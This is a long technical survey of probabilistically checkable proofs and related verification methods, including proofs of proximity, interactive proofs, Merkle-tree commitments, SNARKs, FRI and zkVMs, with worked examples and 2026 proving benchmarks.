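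Babai and colleagues used an older method, *sum-check*, to check that a polynomial's values over the whole grid add up to a stated total. With ordinary numbers, if the squares of the values add up to zero, every value must be zero. In the three-variable case, the proof gives a polynomial in x₁ alone that is supposed to be the sum over the other two variables. The checker confirms that this polynomial's values at 0 to 99 add up to the stated total, then picks a random value for x₁ and does the same with x₂ and x₃. At the end it reads one value of the original polynomial.

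If the stated total is false, the first one-variable polynomial must be false too, because the true one wouldn't add up to that total. Two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d points, so at a random point the false one probably gives a false value, which becomes the false total for the next round. The error continues from round to round until the checker reads the original polynomial and finds the mismatch. In Reyzin's analysis, the checker misses the error with probability at most md/|F|, where m is the number of variables and |F| is the field's size.

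### Composition

These tests read only a few symbols, but some are large. A polynomial on one line of the example has 298 coefficients, or about 3,600 bits. In general, the number of bits in a symbol grows as a power of log n, but the theorem requires the number of bits read to be constant.

Arora and Safra dealt with this by *composition*. The checker's coin flips determine which symbols to read and which condition they must satisfy. The claim that those symbols satisfy the condition is much smaller than the original claim. For every possible outcome of the coin flips, the producer writes a separate PCP, called an inner proof, for the corresponding small claim. The checker then flips its coins and reads a few bits of the inner proof for that outcome instead of reading the symbols in full.

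Many inner proofs involve the same symbol, so a dishonest producer might assume a different version of it in each. To prevent this, the proof also contains each symbol in encoded form, and every inner check compares a few bits with that encoding.

The original proof of the theorem used composition twice. The first composition placed one polynomial-based PCP inside another, which shrank the claims to about a power of log log n bits. At that size, the exponentially long PCP for quadratic equations is short enough to use in the second composition. The 2025 paper by Amireddy and colleagues uses only one composition.

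Their 2026 proof replaces composition with a re-encoding of the large symbols. Suppose a symbol is a polynomial in x of degree at most 99. The encoding introduces 20 new variables, ten for the possible tens digits of an exponent and ten for the units digits, so that x^37 becomes the variable for "three tens" times the variable for "seven units". The result has degree 2, and a checker can test it with a constant number of reads. To evaluate the original polynomial, the checker replaces each new variable with the matching power of x, such as x^30 for "three tens" and x^7 for "seven units". Using more digits in a smaller base keeps the encoding short.

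The pseudocode for the new checker takes about a page, and that for an honest producer takes another. Someone else has already formalized the proof in Lean, a program that checks every step of a formal proof.

### Dinur's gap amplification

Irit Dinur's 2007 proof of the theorem instead treats each edge of a graph as a test that reads the two colours at its ends and fails if they match. If the graph has no 3-colouring, every way of colouring it with three colours fails at least one test, but this may be only one test in a million. Each round of *gap amplification* builds a new set of tests in which the share of failed tests is about twice as large, until it reaches a constant.

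In the new version, each vertex has a list of colours for all the vertices within a few steps of it. Each test follows a random path through the old graph and compares the colours that the lists at its two ends contain for the vertices along the path. A path of several edges is more likely than a single edge to include a violated edge, provided the graph is connected well enough for random paths to spread out. The lists make the symbols larger, so a composition step makes them small again but loses part of the gain.

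For a graph with a million edges, about 20 doublings are enough. Each round multiplies the length of the proof by a constant. The number of rounds grows as log n, so together they lengthen the proof by a polynomial factor.

### How short the proofs can be

The first proofs of the theorem gave a polynomial length but were not designed to keep it close to n. Gay and Jeronimo (2026) describe the progress since then and add the latest improvement in *Constant-Query PCPs of length O(n log n) for Circuit-SAT*. In the table, ε is any fixed positive number and c is a constant.

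| Year | Length of the proof | Bits read |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | n^(1+ε) | a power of log n |
| 1994 | n^(1+ε) | constant |
| 2006 | n · exp((log n)^ε) | constant |
| 2007–08 | n · (log n)^c | constant |
| 2016 | proportional to n | n^ε |
| November 2026 | proportional to n · log n | constant |

The 2007–08 result combines Dinur's method with a construction by Ben-Sasson and Sudan in which false claims already violate a fairly large share of the tests. Amplification then takes only about log log n rounds, so the length grows much less.

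In Gay and Jeronimo's version, the proof must show that a circuit with n gates and wires has an input that makes it output 1. The proof encodes the wire values with a new kind of locally testable code. Like the codes that Dinur, Evra and colleagues built in 2021, the new codes keep the relative length, the distance and the number of reads constant. Multiplying two of their codewords position by position also gives a codeword of a related code, a property known for polynomials but not for the 2021 codes. The checker needs this property because a rule for a gate, like the rule for a legal colour, involves a product.

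The factor of log n comes entirely from the wiring. A circuit can connect any gate to any other, which is hard to check locally. The producer therefore records how the values reach their destinations through about log n rounds of swaps between nearby positions, and encodes the whole record. No one knows yet whether this factor can be removed while keeping the number of reads constant, which would make the length proportional to n. Gay and Jeronimo set the direction of the work, obtained the results in several rounds with two of OpenAI's models, and then verified the results. They call the constants "astronomical", so no one could use this format in practice.

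*Classical Adversarial Fault-Tolerance and PCPs* (2026) gives another construction, using a new method that comes from research on circuits that keep working when an adversary corrupts some of their parts. Its proofs have length n^(1+ε), and one test detects a false claim with a probability that falls as an inverse power of log n. Both figures are worse than those of earlier PCPs.

### How few bits the checker can read

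Feng's *MAT495 Final Report* (2022) states that a checker has to read at least three bits. Johan Håstad constructed the best-known three-bit checker in 1997. It picks three positions and checks that the sum of their bits is even or odd, whichever the test requires. For any ε above zero, a version of this checker accepts a correct proof with probability at least 1 − ε and a false claim with probability at most 1/2 + ε.

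Neither figure leaves much room for improvement. A random string passes half of all such tests, so the soundness error can't be below 1/2. If honest proofs always passed, a computer could quickly settle any NP question by solving the tests as a system of linear equations. Unless P = NP, a checker that always accepts honest proofs needs to read more than two bits, because a computer can quickly decide whether some string passes every test in a list of two-bit tests.

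Håstad's checker also implies a limit on how well an efficient algorithm can approximate 3-SAT, where the goal is to satisfy as many rules as possible from a list of rules such as "x or y or not z". Each test on three bits is equivalent to four such rules, and a string that fails the test breaks exactly one of them. If the claim is false, at least about half of the tests fail, so at least about one rule in eight is broken. If the claim is true, almost every rule can hold. Telling these two cases apart is as hard as any NP question, so unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee satisfying more than 7/8 of the largest possible number of rules. Setting the variables at random reaches this limit on average, because it satisfies 7/8 of all the rules.

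The length of the proof determines which running times such an argument can rule out. Suppose that deciding 3-SAT exactly takes time exponential in n, as many researchers assume. With a PCP of length n², the argument would exclude only approximation algorithms that take fewer than about 2^√n steps. In *Quasi-Linear Size PCPs with Small Soundness from HDX*, Bafna, Minzer and Vyas (2024) use a proof only slightly longer than n to show that, under the same assumption, beating 7/8 takes more than 2^(n/(log n)^C) steps, where C depends on the improvement.

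Their checker reads two symbols from a larger alphabet instead of three bits. The soundness error ε can be arbitrarily small, though a smaller error makes the proof longer. The proof's length is n times a power of log n, and the exponent in that power had been doubly exponential in a power of 1/ε. *Polynomial Swap Coboundary Expansion with Applications to LTCs and PCPs* (Dikstein, Oppenheim and Valentiner-Branth, 2026) makes it singly exponential. The paper also reports a different construction from the same year in which the exponent doesn't depend on ε. *Low-soundness direct-product testers and PCPs from Kaufman–Oppenheim complexes* (O'Donnell and Singer, 2025) uses more elementary building blocks.

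A checker can even use tests that read only two symbols, where each value of one symbol leaves only one acceptable value for the other. For any ε and δ above zero, an honest proof passes at least 1 − ε of the tests, and any proof of a false claim passes at most δ. Subhash Khot conjectured this in 2002, and it became known as the Unique Games Conjecture. An OpenAI model proved it in September 2026, in a paper listed in the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026).

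Demanding the lowest possible error can also make a proof much longer. In *Sound 3-Query PCPPs Are Long*, Ben-Sasson, Harsha and colleagues show that any checker that uses three reads to test whether an artifact is close to having a property needs an exponentially long proof to achieve the best possible soundness.

### Rewriting any formal proof

In most of these results the checker still reads the whole statement, which would take too long for the huge computations that Babai and colleagues had in mind. In 1991 they proved that a producer can rewrite any formal proof of length N, in time N^(1+ε), as a *transparent* proof that a checker can verify in time (log N)^(O(1/ε)). The checking time includes the time spent on the statement, which must be encoded with an error-correcting code.

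A smaller ε reduces the producer's work but raises the exponent in the checker's time. For a proof of a trillion symbols, an ε of 0.1 multiplies the producer's work by about 16, and an ε of 0.25 multiplies it by 1,000, leaving out constant factors. The logarithm of a trillion is about 40, and 40^7 is a sixth of a trillion, but 40^8 is more than six trillion. With an exponent of 8, the checker would finish sooner by reading the original proof. Babai and colleagues' result therefore guarantees a saving for sufficiently long proofs, which may be longer than any that exist.

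The rewriting starts from a record of a computer checking the original proof step by step. An error in the record always produces a contradiction between two entries, but they may be far apart. For example, step 900,000 may use a value that differs from the one stored at step 12. If each entry also includes the time when the computer last used the same memory cell, sorting a copy of the record by that time brings the two entries together.

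A fixed network of simple components can do the sorting and the comparisons. The record of what the network does is a colouring of a known graph in which only certain combinations of neighbouring colours are legal. The producer extends this colouring to a low-degree polynomial, adds the tables for sum-check, and then encodes everything once more so that the checker can tolerate some damage to the proof.

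### Why the statement must arrive in a code

A checker that reads only a few places can't tell a long statement from a slightly different one. Suppose the statement is that a program gives a certain total when run on a list of a million payments. A dishonest producer changes one payment, runs the program correctly on the altered list, and writes a flawless proof of the new result. This proves a different statement, but a checker that compares only a sample of the payments will probably not notice.

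If the statement is given as a Reed–Solomon codeword four times as long as the list of payments, changing one payment changes at least 75% of the codeword's symbols. The checker can then read a few symbols of the encoded statement and test whether the proof is about that statement. Arora and Safra say that a few bits of the encoded input give the checker "global" knowledge of the whole input.

The encoded statement can contain some errors. If it is within about 10% of a valid codeword, that codeword is unique, and acceptance shows that the corrected statement is true.

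A short statement with a long proof doesn't need to be encoded, since the checker can read the whole statement. Babai and colleagues consider such cases rare, even in mathematics, because a self-contained statement has to include its background. For a theorem in topology, that would mean the relevant definitions from logic, algebra, geometry and analysis, along with the axioms and the rules of inference.

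### What the checker and the producer must supply

The claim has to be completely formal. Babai and colleagues admit that formal theorems become "very large and ugly", but computers can handle them. For a computation, the user must also specify what counts as evidence for an answer, and a poor choice can make the producer's task much harder. For example, if the user accepts only a divisor as evidence that a number is not prime, the producer has to find one, which may take far longer than running a modern primality test.

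The producer has to rewrite the proof as a PCP, and somebody must fill any gaps in the argument first. The producer doesn't necessarily have to write out the whole PCP, since a program that computes any requested bit can save a great deal of space.

Such a program might choose its answers after seeing the checker's questions. In the example with quadratic equations, a producer could answer 0 to the first eleven questions of a run and then choose the twelfth answer to satisfy the final check. It would pass almost every time without having a solution. The soundness guarantee applies only if the producer fixes the whole string before the checker asks for any part of it.

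Babai and colleagues suggest running a second, separate copy of the program. After questioning the first copy, the checker asks the second copy one of the same questions, chosen at random. The second copy has not received the others. If the two answers differ, the checker rejects. It repeats the procedure to catch programs that only occasionally adapt their answers to earlier questions. This works only if the two copies can't communicate. With a single producer, the checker can require the producer to commit to the string before the questioning starts.

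## Can a proof vouch for an artifact the checker has not read?

If a theorem fits on one page, a checker can read it in full and use a PCP to confirm it from a few bits of the proof, even if the proof fills 15,000 pages. But when the long object is part of the claim, as in "This million-line program never divides by zero," a checker that hasn't read the program doesn't know exactly which claim it is judging. Babai and colleagues avoided this problem by requiring the statement to be encoded with an error-correcting code, but programs, reports and datasets aren't normally encoded this way.

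### Why a proof can't rule out a single error

Suppose a file of n bits should contain an even number of ones, so flipping any one bit of a correct file makes it incorrect. The producer supplies a proof of any length, and the checker always accepts a correct file with its proof. In each run, the checker reads at most q bits of the file and can read any amount of the proof.

Now someone flips one randomly chosen bit of the file and leaves the proof unchanged, so the single-error argument still applies. The checker misses the flipped bit with probability at least 1 − q/n, and then it accepts a file with an odd number of ones. To keep its soundness error at or below δ, it must therefore read at least (1 − δ)n bits of the file.

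No proof, however long, improves this bound. Even if the proof is a copy of the original file, the checker can't be sure the copy matches the file without comparing them almost everywhere. Questioning the producer doesn't help either, because the producer can keep answering as if the file were unaltered. The same limit holds for the claim that all 10,000 statements in a report are true.

A short proof can establish with certainty that a long artifact has a flaw, but not that it has none. To show that a report contains a false statement, the producer only has to identify the statement, and the checker looks it up. To show that a report contradicts itself, the producer identifies the two conflicting statements, and the checker looks up both.

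### Two proofs about lists

Proofs become useful again if the checker only needs to know that the artifact is close to having the property. Property testers already check only for this, but some of them need many queries. In *Fast approximate PCPs*, Ergün, Kumar and Rubinfeld studied how much a proof from the producer can reduce the checker's work.

Suppose a company moves a million different customer records to a new system, which stores them in another order. A checker must determine whether the old and new lists hold the same records. Without help, it has no way to locate a given record in the new list. If it draws 100 random records from each list, the two samples have a record in common only about 1% of the time, even if nothing went wrong. To expect one match, it needs samples of about 1,000 records, or √n for lists of n records. To notice a 1% difference by counting matches, it needs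 about 250,000 records from each list.

The producer can help by writing two tables of pointers. Table A gives, for each position in the old list, the position of the same record in the new list. Table B maps positions in the new list back to the old one. The checker picks a random position i in the old list and uses table A to find the position j in the new one. It then confirms that the records at i and j are the same and that table B leads from j back to i.

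Table B prevents the producer from using one record twice. If a list contains 7 twice and its supposed copy contains 7 only once, the producer can point both 7s to the same place in the copy, but table B can point back to only one of them. The positions that pass the check therefore correspond to separate places in the copy. If the lists share fewer than 99% of their records, each check fails more than 1% of the time, and 299 checks expose the difference at least 95% of the time. Each check reads two records and two pointers, so 299 checks take 1,196 reads, regardless of the lists' length.

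Another of their protocols checks that nearly all the items in a list are distinct. The checker picks a random position, reads the item there, and tells the producer the item but not its position. The producer must then name the position, which it can always do if no item repeats. But if the item occurs in three places, the producer can only guess which one the checker read, and is right one time in three. Overall, the producer's chance of answering correctly is at most the number of different items divided by the length of the list.

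If a million records include 10,000 duplicated pairs, each question has a 99% chance of missing the duplicates, so 299 questions expose them 95% of the time. An unaided checker needs about 17,300 reads for the same assurance. With a billion records and the same share of duplicates, an unaided checker needs about 548,000 reads, while a checker with help still needs 299 questions.

The producer can also write its answers down beforehand as a sorted list of the items with their positions. The checker then finds each item by binary search, which takes at most 20 reads for a million items. The producer gains nothing by sorting the list wrongly, because a search for a given item still leads to only one position.

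Ergün and colleagues suggest that a website could use this protocol to prove its popularity to advertisers. The advertisers would check a sample of its visitor list for invented entries and question the website to detect duplicates. The paper also gives proofs that a set of items fits into a small number of bins, or that a graph's vertices can be split into two groups with many edges between them. The checker verifies these proofs in time that grows only as a power of log n.

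### PCPs of proximity

A *PCP of proximity* is a proof that lets a checker test an artifact without reading all of it, and one exists for any property that a computer can decide efficiently. In the definition given in *Robust PCPs of Proximity, Shorter PCPs and Applications to Coding* (Ben-Sasson, Goldreich and colleagues, 2004), the checker can query any position of the artifact or the proof, and reads from both count toward its total number of queries. It must accept an artifact that has the property and comes with the right proof. If the artifact is ε-far from having the property, the checker must reject it with substantial probability, whatever the proof contains.

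The PCP for quadratic equations needs only one more check to become a PCP of proximity. Suppose the artifact is a string of bits that should solve a known system of equations. The producer supplies the tables f and g, and the checker tests them as before. If they pass, f is probably close to the correct table for some solution u, but the artifact may not be u. The checker reads the bit at a random position in the artifact and compares it with the same bit of u, which it recovers from two entries of f by local correction.

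If the artifact is 1%-far from every solution, it differs from u in at least 1% of its positions. Fewer than 4% of f's entries are wrong, so local correction works at least 92% of the time, and each comparison exposes a difference with probability at least 0.92%. After 325 comparisons, the chance that all of them miss the difference is below 5%. Including the 36 runs of the earlier tests, the checker reads 325 bits of the artifact and 1,082 bits of the proof, regardless of the number of variables.

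Those tables are far too long to write for any but small systems. Ben-Sasson and colleagues built much shorter proofs, of length n · exp((log n)^c), where n is the size of a circuit that decides the property and c is any fixed number above zero. For a fixed ε, the checker reads a constant number of bits. Without a proof, the checker must read a constant fraction of the string for some lists of three-bit rules.

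PCPs of proximity also simplify composition. An inner proof must show that symbols written elsewhere satisfy a condition, even though the checker reads only a few of their bits, and this is what a PCP of proximity does.

### Questioning the producer

A PCP of proximity has to stay fixed while the checker reads it. In an *interactive proof of proximity*, the checker questions the producer instead, and the producer may adapt its answers to earlier questions. The checker reads every answer in full, so its work depends on the total length of the answers as well as the number of queries it makes to the artifact.

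The simplest version needs only one message. The producer sends a copy of the artifact, and the checker confirms that the copy has the property, then compares it with the artifact in 299 random places. If the artifact is 1%-far from having the property, it differs in at least 1% of its positions from any copy that does have it. This is worthwhile when the copy is cheap to read but the artifact is expensive to query. For example, a machine can read a list of 10,000 true-or-false verdicts instantly, while an expert may need 25 minutes to confirm one of them. (Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, apply more economical proofs of proximity to computations that rely on human judgment.)

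Rothblum, Vadhan and Wigderson (2013), in *Interactive proofs of proximity*, showed that the producer can often send much less than a copy. Their result covers every property in NC, roughly those that many processors working in parallel can decide in time that grows as a power of log n. The checker makes about √n queries to the artifact and reads answers from the producer of about the same total length. The number of rounds grows as a power of log n.

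*A digest of the work of Rothblum, Vadhan, and Wigderson (2013)* (Goldreich, 2026) explains their two-stage method in detail. The first stage uses an older interactive proof to turn the claim that the artifact has the property into a claim about its encoding: that the polynomial extending the artifact takes a particular value at a random point. A checker with time for one quick pass over the artifact could compute this value itself and would then have an exact answer, with a small chance of error.

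A checker without that time has to allow for small differences. Even if the artifact is far from having the property, one of the many strings close to it might match the claimed value by chance, and the checker couldn't distinguish that string from the artifact with only a few reads. The parties therefore run many copies of the first stage in parallel, to get enough claimed values that, with high probability, no string close to a bad artifact matches all of them.

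The second stage tests whether the artifact is close to a string that matches them. In *Batch Verification and Proofs of Proximity with Polylog Overhead* (Rothblum and Rothblum, 2020), the checker repeatedly folds the artifact in half. It shifts the positions in one half at random, multiplies that half's symbols by a random number, and adds them to the symbols in the other half. Errors from the two halves mostly land in different places, so the share of wrong symbols roughly doubles. Finding an error then takes half as many reads of the folded string, but each of those reads requires two reads of the string before folding, so the total stays about the same.

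Ten folds shrink a string of a million symbols to about 1,000, each combining about 1,000 of the original symbols. An error rate that began at 0.1% is now large enough for the checker to find an error by looking in a few places. The producer then sends the short string in full. The checker confirms that the string matches the claimed values and recomputes a few of its symbols from the artifact, which takes a few thousand reads.

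Rothblum and Rothblum proved that the checker can choose the number of queries, q, and read answers of total length n/q times a power of log n. (A version dated June 2026 corrects an error in the original proof.) This helps even with Sudan's example, a list of n values that should come from a polynomial of degree at most n/2. For a million values, an unaided checker has to read more than 500,000 of them to detect any violation. With help, it needs to read on the order of 1,000. However, the logarithmic factors apply to the length of the answers, and (log n)³ is about 8,000 for a list this long, so the answers might be longer than the list.

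Further improvement is limited. Under a reasonable cryptographic assumption, some properties in NC require the number of queries times the length of the answers to be at least proportional to n. Restricting the number of rounds also limits efficiency. Rothblum and colleagues give a two-round protocol with about n^(3/4) queries and answers of the same total length, and they prove unconditionally that some properties require a total of at least about √n in two rounds. For any other constant number of rounds, the total must still grow as some power of n.

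Gur and Rothblum studied proofs in which the producer sends one message and the checker sends nothing back. For some properties, these proofs require exponentially fewer queries than testing without help, but for others they are exponentially worse than interactive proofs. For some properties, even a message whose length is a constant fraction of the artifact's barely reduces the number of queries.

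### Data seen only through samples

Sometimes the checker can't choose what to read. A buyer of medical data might receive only randomly drawn records and want to know how many different diagnoses the whole dataset contains. The theory treats such data as a probability distribution over N possible values.

Estimating how many of a distribution's N possible values occur, or how far the distribution is from uniform, takes on the order of N/log N samples without help, as Herman and Rothblum (2022) note in *Verifying The Unseen*. For a million possible values, this is about 50,000 samples, ignoring constant factors. Chiesa and Gur (2017) began the study of proofs for this setting in *Proofs of Proximity for Distribution Testing*. Herman and Rothblum then showed that, for any property that doesn't depend on how the values are labelled, the checker needs only two messages and about √N samples,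 or 1,000 in this example. In later work by Herman and Rothblum, the producer also has only samples, and the protocol covers a much wider class of properties.

Chiesa and Gur also showed that the checker needs at least on the order of √N samples, even to verify that all N values are equally likely. The checker knows what an honest producer would say about the uniform distribution, so it could generate those messages itself and turn any protocol into a test that needs no producer. But with far fewer samples, it would almost never draw the same value twice, whether all N values were equally likely or only a random half of them ever occurred, so it couldn't reliably distinguish the two cases.

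The opposite claim, that a distribution is far from uniform, is again much easier to prove. Canonne, Polgar and colleagues (2026) show in *Verification of Statistical Properties* that the checker can verify it with a number of samples that does not depend on N. They point out that a company selling data is more likely to want to prove this claim, because few customers would pay for uniform noise.

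A guessing game shows how so few samples can be enough. In each round, the checker secretly flips a coin and sends the producer either the value from a random record or a value picked uniformly from all N. The producer must say which it was. Suppose only half of the possible values occur in the data, all equally often. A producer that knows which ones they are can answer "data" for those and "uniform" for the rest, and be right 75% of the time. If the data is uniform, the two kinds of message look the same, and no strategy is right more than half the time. The checker can tell the two cases apart more than 99% of the time by requiring at least 63 right answers in 100 rounds, which uses about 50 records.

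Both this game and the test for distinct items depend on the checker keeping a random choice secret. If the checker's messages may contain only random bits unrelated to its samples, the best known protocol for label-independent properties needs about N^(2/3) samples, or 10,000 for a million values, according to *Differentially Private Verification of Distribution Properties* (Du, Tankala and colleagues, 2026). Du, Tankala and colleagues also prove that if the checker must protect the people whose records it holds, and the privacy requirement is strict enough, secret choices no longer give a substantial advantage in protocols with one question and one answer.

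*Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) deals with claims about how well an AI model performs on questions drawn from some source. In the paper's simplest protocol, the checker draws a random sample of questions, the producer sends a verdict on the model's answer to each, and the checker then evaluates a few of those answers itself.

Suppose the producer claims that 90% of the model's answers are correct, and the checker wants to reject any model that scores 88% or less. The checker draws 11,500 questions at random and requires at least 89.5% of the producer's verdicts on the answers to be favourable. A model whose true score is 88% will score below 88.5% on this sample about 95% of the time. The producer would then have to falsify at least 1% of the verdicts to pass, and the checker would catch this 95% of the time by evaluating 299 randomly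 chosen answers itself. The checker therefore wrongly accepts such a model less than 10% of the time. Without the producer's verdicts, it would have to evaluate about 2,070 answers to do as well.

In general, if the score the checker should accept and the score it should reject differ by g, the producer's help reduces the number of evaluations the checker makes from the order of 1/g² to the order of 1/g. The number of fresh questions the checker must draw stays on the order of 1/g², unless the questions come from a generator that both parties can run with chosen random inputs. Couteau and colleagues give a protocol that still works when the two parties judge some answers differently, as long as the gap is more than twice their average disagreement. If the parties disagree on 1% of answers, for example, the checker can't use the protocol to verify a score to within a gap of 2% or less.

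### What encoding and help each add

The table compares what a checker can learn about a long artifact without reading most of it. The counts are for a fixed ε and leave out logarithmic factors.

| Format | Producer's help | What the checker can learn | Reading required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | The artifact is close to having the property | From a constant number of positions to a constant fraction of the artifact, depending on the property |
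| Ordinary | A fixed proof | The artifact is close to having the property, for any property a computer can decide efficiently | A constant number of positions in the artifact and proof |
| Ordinary | Answers to questions | The artifact is close to having the property, for any property in NC | About √n positions, and answers of about the same length |
| Encoded | None | Whether two artifacts are identical, if both encodings are valid | A constant number of positions |
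| Encoded | A fixed proof | The encoded artifact has the property exactly | A constant number of positions in a suitable encoding |

The exact guarantee in the last row applies only to the text encoded in the codeword. Comparing a separate readable copy with that text in a few places shows only that the two are close, so anyone who needs the exact guarantee should use the text decoded from the codeword. Decoding requires a machine to read the whole codeword, but nobody has to check the text again.

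## How are such proofs used in practice, and what do they cost the producer?

A PCP saves time only if the checker can jump to any position in a long string that the producer can no longer change. Two parties communicating over a network don't share such a string. If the producer sends all of it, the checker has to receive every bit and keep track of the order, which takes longer than reading the original, shorter proof (Micali, 2000, *Computationally Sound Proofs*). If the producer keeps the string and answers questions about it, a dishonest producer can adapt its answers to the questions.

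Babai and colleagues addressed this by questioning a second copy of the producer, but a checker can rarely be sure that two copies on someone else's computers aren't communicating. (A checker that runs the producer on its own machine can rewind it between questions, as Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) propose in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*.) Practical systems mostly use a commitment instead.

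### Fixing a billion positions with one hash

A *hash function* turns a string of any length into a short one, here 32 bytes. With a good hash function, nobody can find a *collision*, meaning two different strings with the same hash. A single hash of the whole PCP would commit the producer to it, but the checker would then need the whole PCP to confirm even one bit. A *Merkle tree* instead lets the producer reveal one position at a time.

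Suppose the PCP has 2^30 positions, about a billion. The producer builds the tree as follows:

1. It hashes the symbol at each position, which gives 2^30 hashes.
2. It joins neighbouring hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which leaves 2^29.
3. It repeats this until, after 30 rounds of pairing, one hash remains. This is the *root*, and the producer sends it to the checker.

To open a position, the producer sends the symbol and its 30 *sibling* hashes, one for each round. The checker hashes the symbol, joins the result to the first sibling, hashes the pair, and continues up the tree. If the last hash matches the root, the checker accepts the symbol. For each opening, the checker computes 31 hashes and the producer sends 960 bytes of sibling hashes.

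If the producer later opens the same position with a different symbol, the two chains of hashes start from different symbols but end at the same root. At some step, two different inputs must therefore have produced the same hash. Finding such a collision by brute force takes about 2^128 attempts for a 32-byte hash.

### Kilian's conversation and Micali's single message

In 1992, Joe Kilian used this tree to turn a PCP into a short conversation. The checker chooses a hash function, and the producer writes the PCP and sends the root. The checker waits until it has the root before choosing at random which positions to read. For a PCP of a billion positions and a test that reads 432 of them, the siblings needed to check the answers against the root total about 415 kilobytes, or less when several positions share siblings.

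The result is called an *argument* rather than a proof because it is sound only against producers that can't find collisions. A *succinct* argument is short and quick to check.

Micali removed the back-and-forth between producer and checker. The producer hashes the root and uses the output, instead of the checker's coin flips, to determine the questions. It can't choose the questions itself, because any change to the PCP changes the root and therefore the questions. The producer can then put the root and the openings in one file that anyone can check at any time. Micali proved that this works if the hash function behaves like a random function, and conjectured that a real hash function could be used instead.

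However, the producer can now retry in private. If its false proof fails, it can change an unimportant bit, get a new root, and try the new questions. With a soundness error of 5%, it would succeed after about 20 attempts on average. The error must therefore be so small that nobody could make enough attempts. The usual target is 2^−128, or "128 bits of security". In the PCP for quadratic equations, one run exposes a false claim at least 8% of the time, so reaching the target takes 1,065 runs instead of 36. For a tree of this size, the siblings grow from 415 kilobytes to about 12 megabytes.

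Such a file is now called a *SNARK*, short for succinct non-interactive argument of knowledge. Many SNARKs are also *zero-knowledge*, meaning they reveal nothing about the producer's private data beyond the truth of the statement. People use the prefix "zk" for the whole field, even where nobody needs the secrecy.

### Interactive oracle proofs

A PCP has to contain an answer to every question the checker might ask, such as a polynomial for every possible line through a table. In an *interactive oracle proof*, the producer writes several long messages and the checker sends random numbers between them, so the producer only has to write what is needed for those numbers. The checker still reads just a few symbols of each message. According to Guan and colleagues, most practical proof systems start from this design. The producer commits to each message with its own Merkle tree, and a hash again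 replaces the checker's random numbers.

FRI, a widely used protocol of this kind, tests whether a string is close to a Reed–Solomon codeword. A checker can't do this alone by reading a few symbols, but the producer can help by folding the polynomial. Take

f(x) = 3 + 2x + 5x² + 4x³.

Its even and odd terms give two shorter polynomials, 3 + 5y and 2 + 4y, where y stands for x². The checker sends a random number, say 10, and the producer writes out the values of

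(3 + 5y) + 10·(2 + 4y) = 23 + 45y.

The degree has fallen from 3 to 1, and the number of points has halved because x and −x have the same square. To check the fold at y = 1, the checker reads f(1) = 14 and f(−1) = 2. The value of the even part is half their sum, 8, and the value of the odd part is half their difference, 6. The new string should therefore contain 8 + 10 × 6 = 68 at that point, and it does, since 23 + 45 = 68.

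If a message of 1,024 values has a codeword of 4,096 symbols, ten folds reduce it to four symbols, which must all be equal. Following one random position through all ten folds takes about 20 reads.

This test works only if folding rarely turns a bad string into a good one. A property called a *proximity gap* guarantees this. As Goyal and Guruswami (2025) describe it in *Optimal Proximity Gaps for Subspace-Design Codes and (Random) Reed-Solomon Codes*, when a family of strings has enough algebraic structure, either all of them are close to codewords or most of them are far. So a bad string stays bad after folding for nearly every random number the checker could send.

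### Proving that a program ran correctly

Early systems required a new set of equations for each task. A *zero-knowledge virtual machine*, or zkVM, instead proves the execution of ordinary programs, usually compiled for RISC-V, an open set of processor instructions. *Revealing Semantic Gaps in Zero-Knowledge Virtual Machines via Obligation-Targeted Semantic Fuzzing* (2026) explains the steps. The zkVM runs the program and records the contents of its registers and memory in a table, with one row per instruction. Each row must satisfy polynomial equations. For example, in an addition, the value in the result register must equal the sum of the two inputs, modulo 2^32. The producer commits to the table and proves that all the equations hold at once.

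The designers must write an equation for everything that matters. If they forget to constrain one cell, a producer can put any value there and still give a valid proof.

### What a hash of the artifact achieves

A typical statement for a zkVM is "The program with hash A, run on the data with hash B, gives the total 7,412." The checker needs only the two hashes, the total and the proof. Changing a single payment in the data changes B, so the statement applies only to that exact file, with no allowance for a small fraction of errors.

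The single-error argument still applies. Anyone who wants to know whether the proof is about their copy of the data has to hash that copy, which requires a machine to read every byte, though no person has to read any of it. At a gigabyte a second, reading a terabyte takes about 17 minutes.

Receiving the data can also be a bottleneck. Neuder (2026), in *A native zkEVM scales bandwidth, not just execution*, considers Ethereum's plan for nodes to check a proof of each block instead of re-executing its transactions. Larger blocks would still take proportionally longer to download, which could cancel out the time saved on execution.

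*Verifiable Provenance of Software Artifacts with Zero-Knowledge Compilation* (2026) applies the method to compiled programs. Reviewers read source code, but users run the machine code compiled from it and normally have to trust whoever compiled it. The paper's system runs a C compiler inside a zkVM and produces a proof that links the machine code to its source. A user can then hash the program and check the proof to confirm which source it came from. The tests covered 200 randomly generated programs, as well as files from two widely used cryptography libraries. The proofs ranged from hundreds of kilobytes to more than 100 megabytes. They show only that the compilation was correct, so a security hole in the source will also be in the compiled program.

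### What general-purpose proofs cost in 2026

Ethereum is the most demanding public test of these systems, because it adds a block of transactions every 12 seconds and a proof should be ready before the next block. The table shows how much hardware the producers needed. The first row comes from The Block's *Succinct introduces zkVM ‘SP1 Hypercube,’ claims real-time Ethereum proving*. The others come from three posts by Sun (2026) for Axiom, the company that develops the OpenVM zkVM: *Proving Ethereum in Real Time with OpenVM 2.0*, *Faster Real-Time Proving with OpenVM 2.0 Beta* and *Proving Ethereum in Real Time on 4 GPUs*.

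| Date | Graphics cards | Time to prove a block |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | About 200 RTX 4090 | Under 12 seconds |
| January 2026 | 16 RTX 5090 | 99% within 11.8 seconds |
| April 2026 | 16 RTX 5090 | 99% within 7.9 seconds |
| July 2026 | 4 RTX 5090 | 99% within 9.7 seconds |
| July 2026 | 16 RTX 5090 | 99% within 3.7 seconds |

OpenVM's proofs are smaller than 300 kilobytes, so each has room for fewer than 10,000 hashes, which an ordinary processor can recompute in milliseconds. In 1991, by contrast, Babai and colleagues could guarantee a saving only for extremely long proofs.

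Producing a proof still takes far more computation than running the program. In August 2025, a16z crypto's *Jolt gets a 6× speedup* reported that proving a program with Jolt, the firm's own zkVM, took just under 100,000 times as much work as running it, and that other systems took around a million times as much. Graphics cards greatly reduce the time this takes by doing many calculations in parallel. In April 2026, OpenVM proved 19.4 million program steps a second on one RTX 5090. A processor core that runs four billion steps a second is about 200 times faster.

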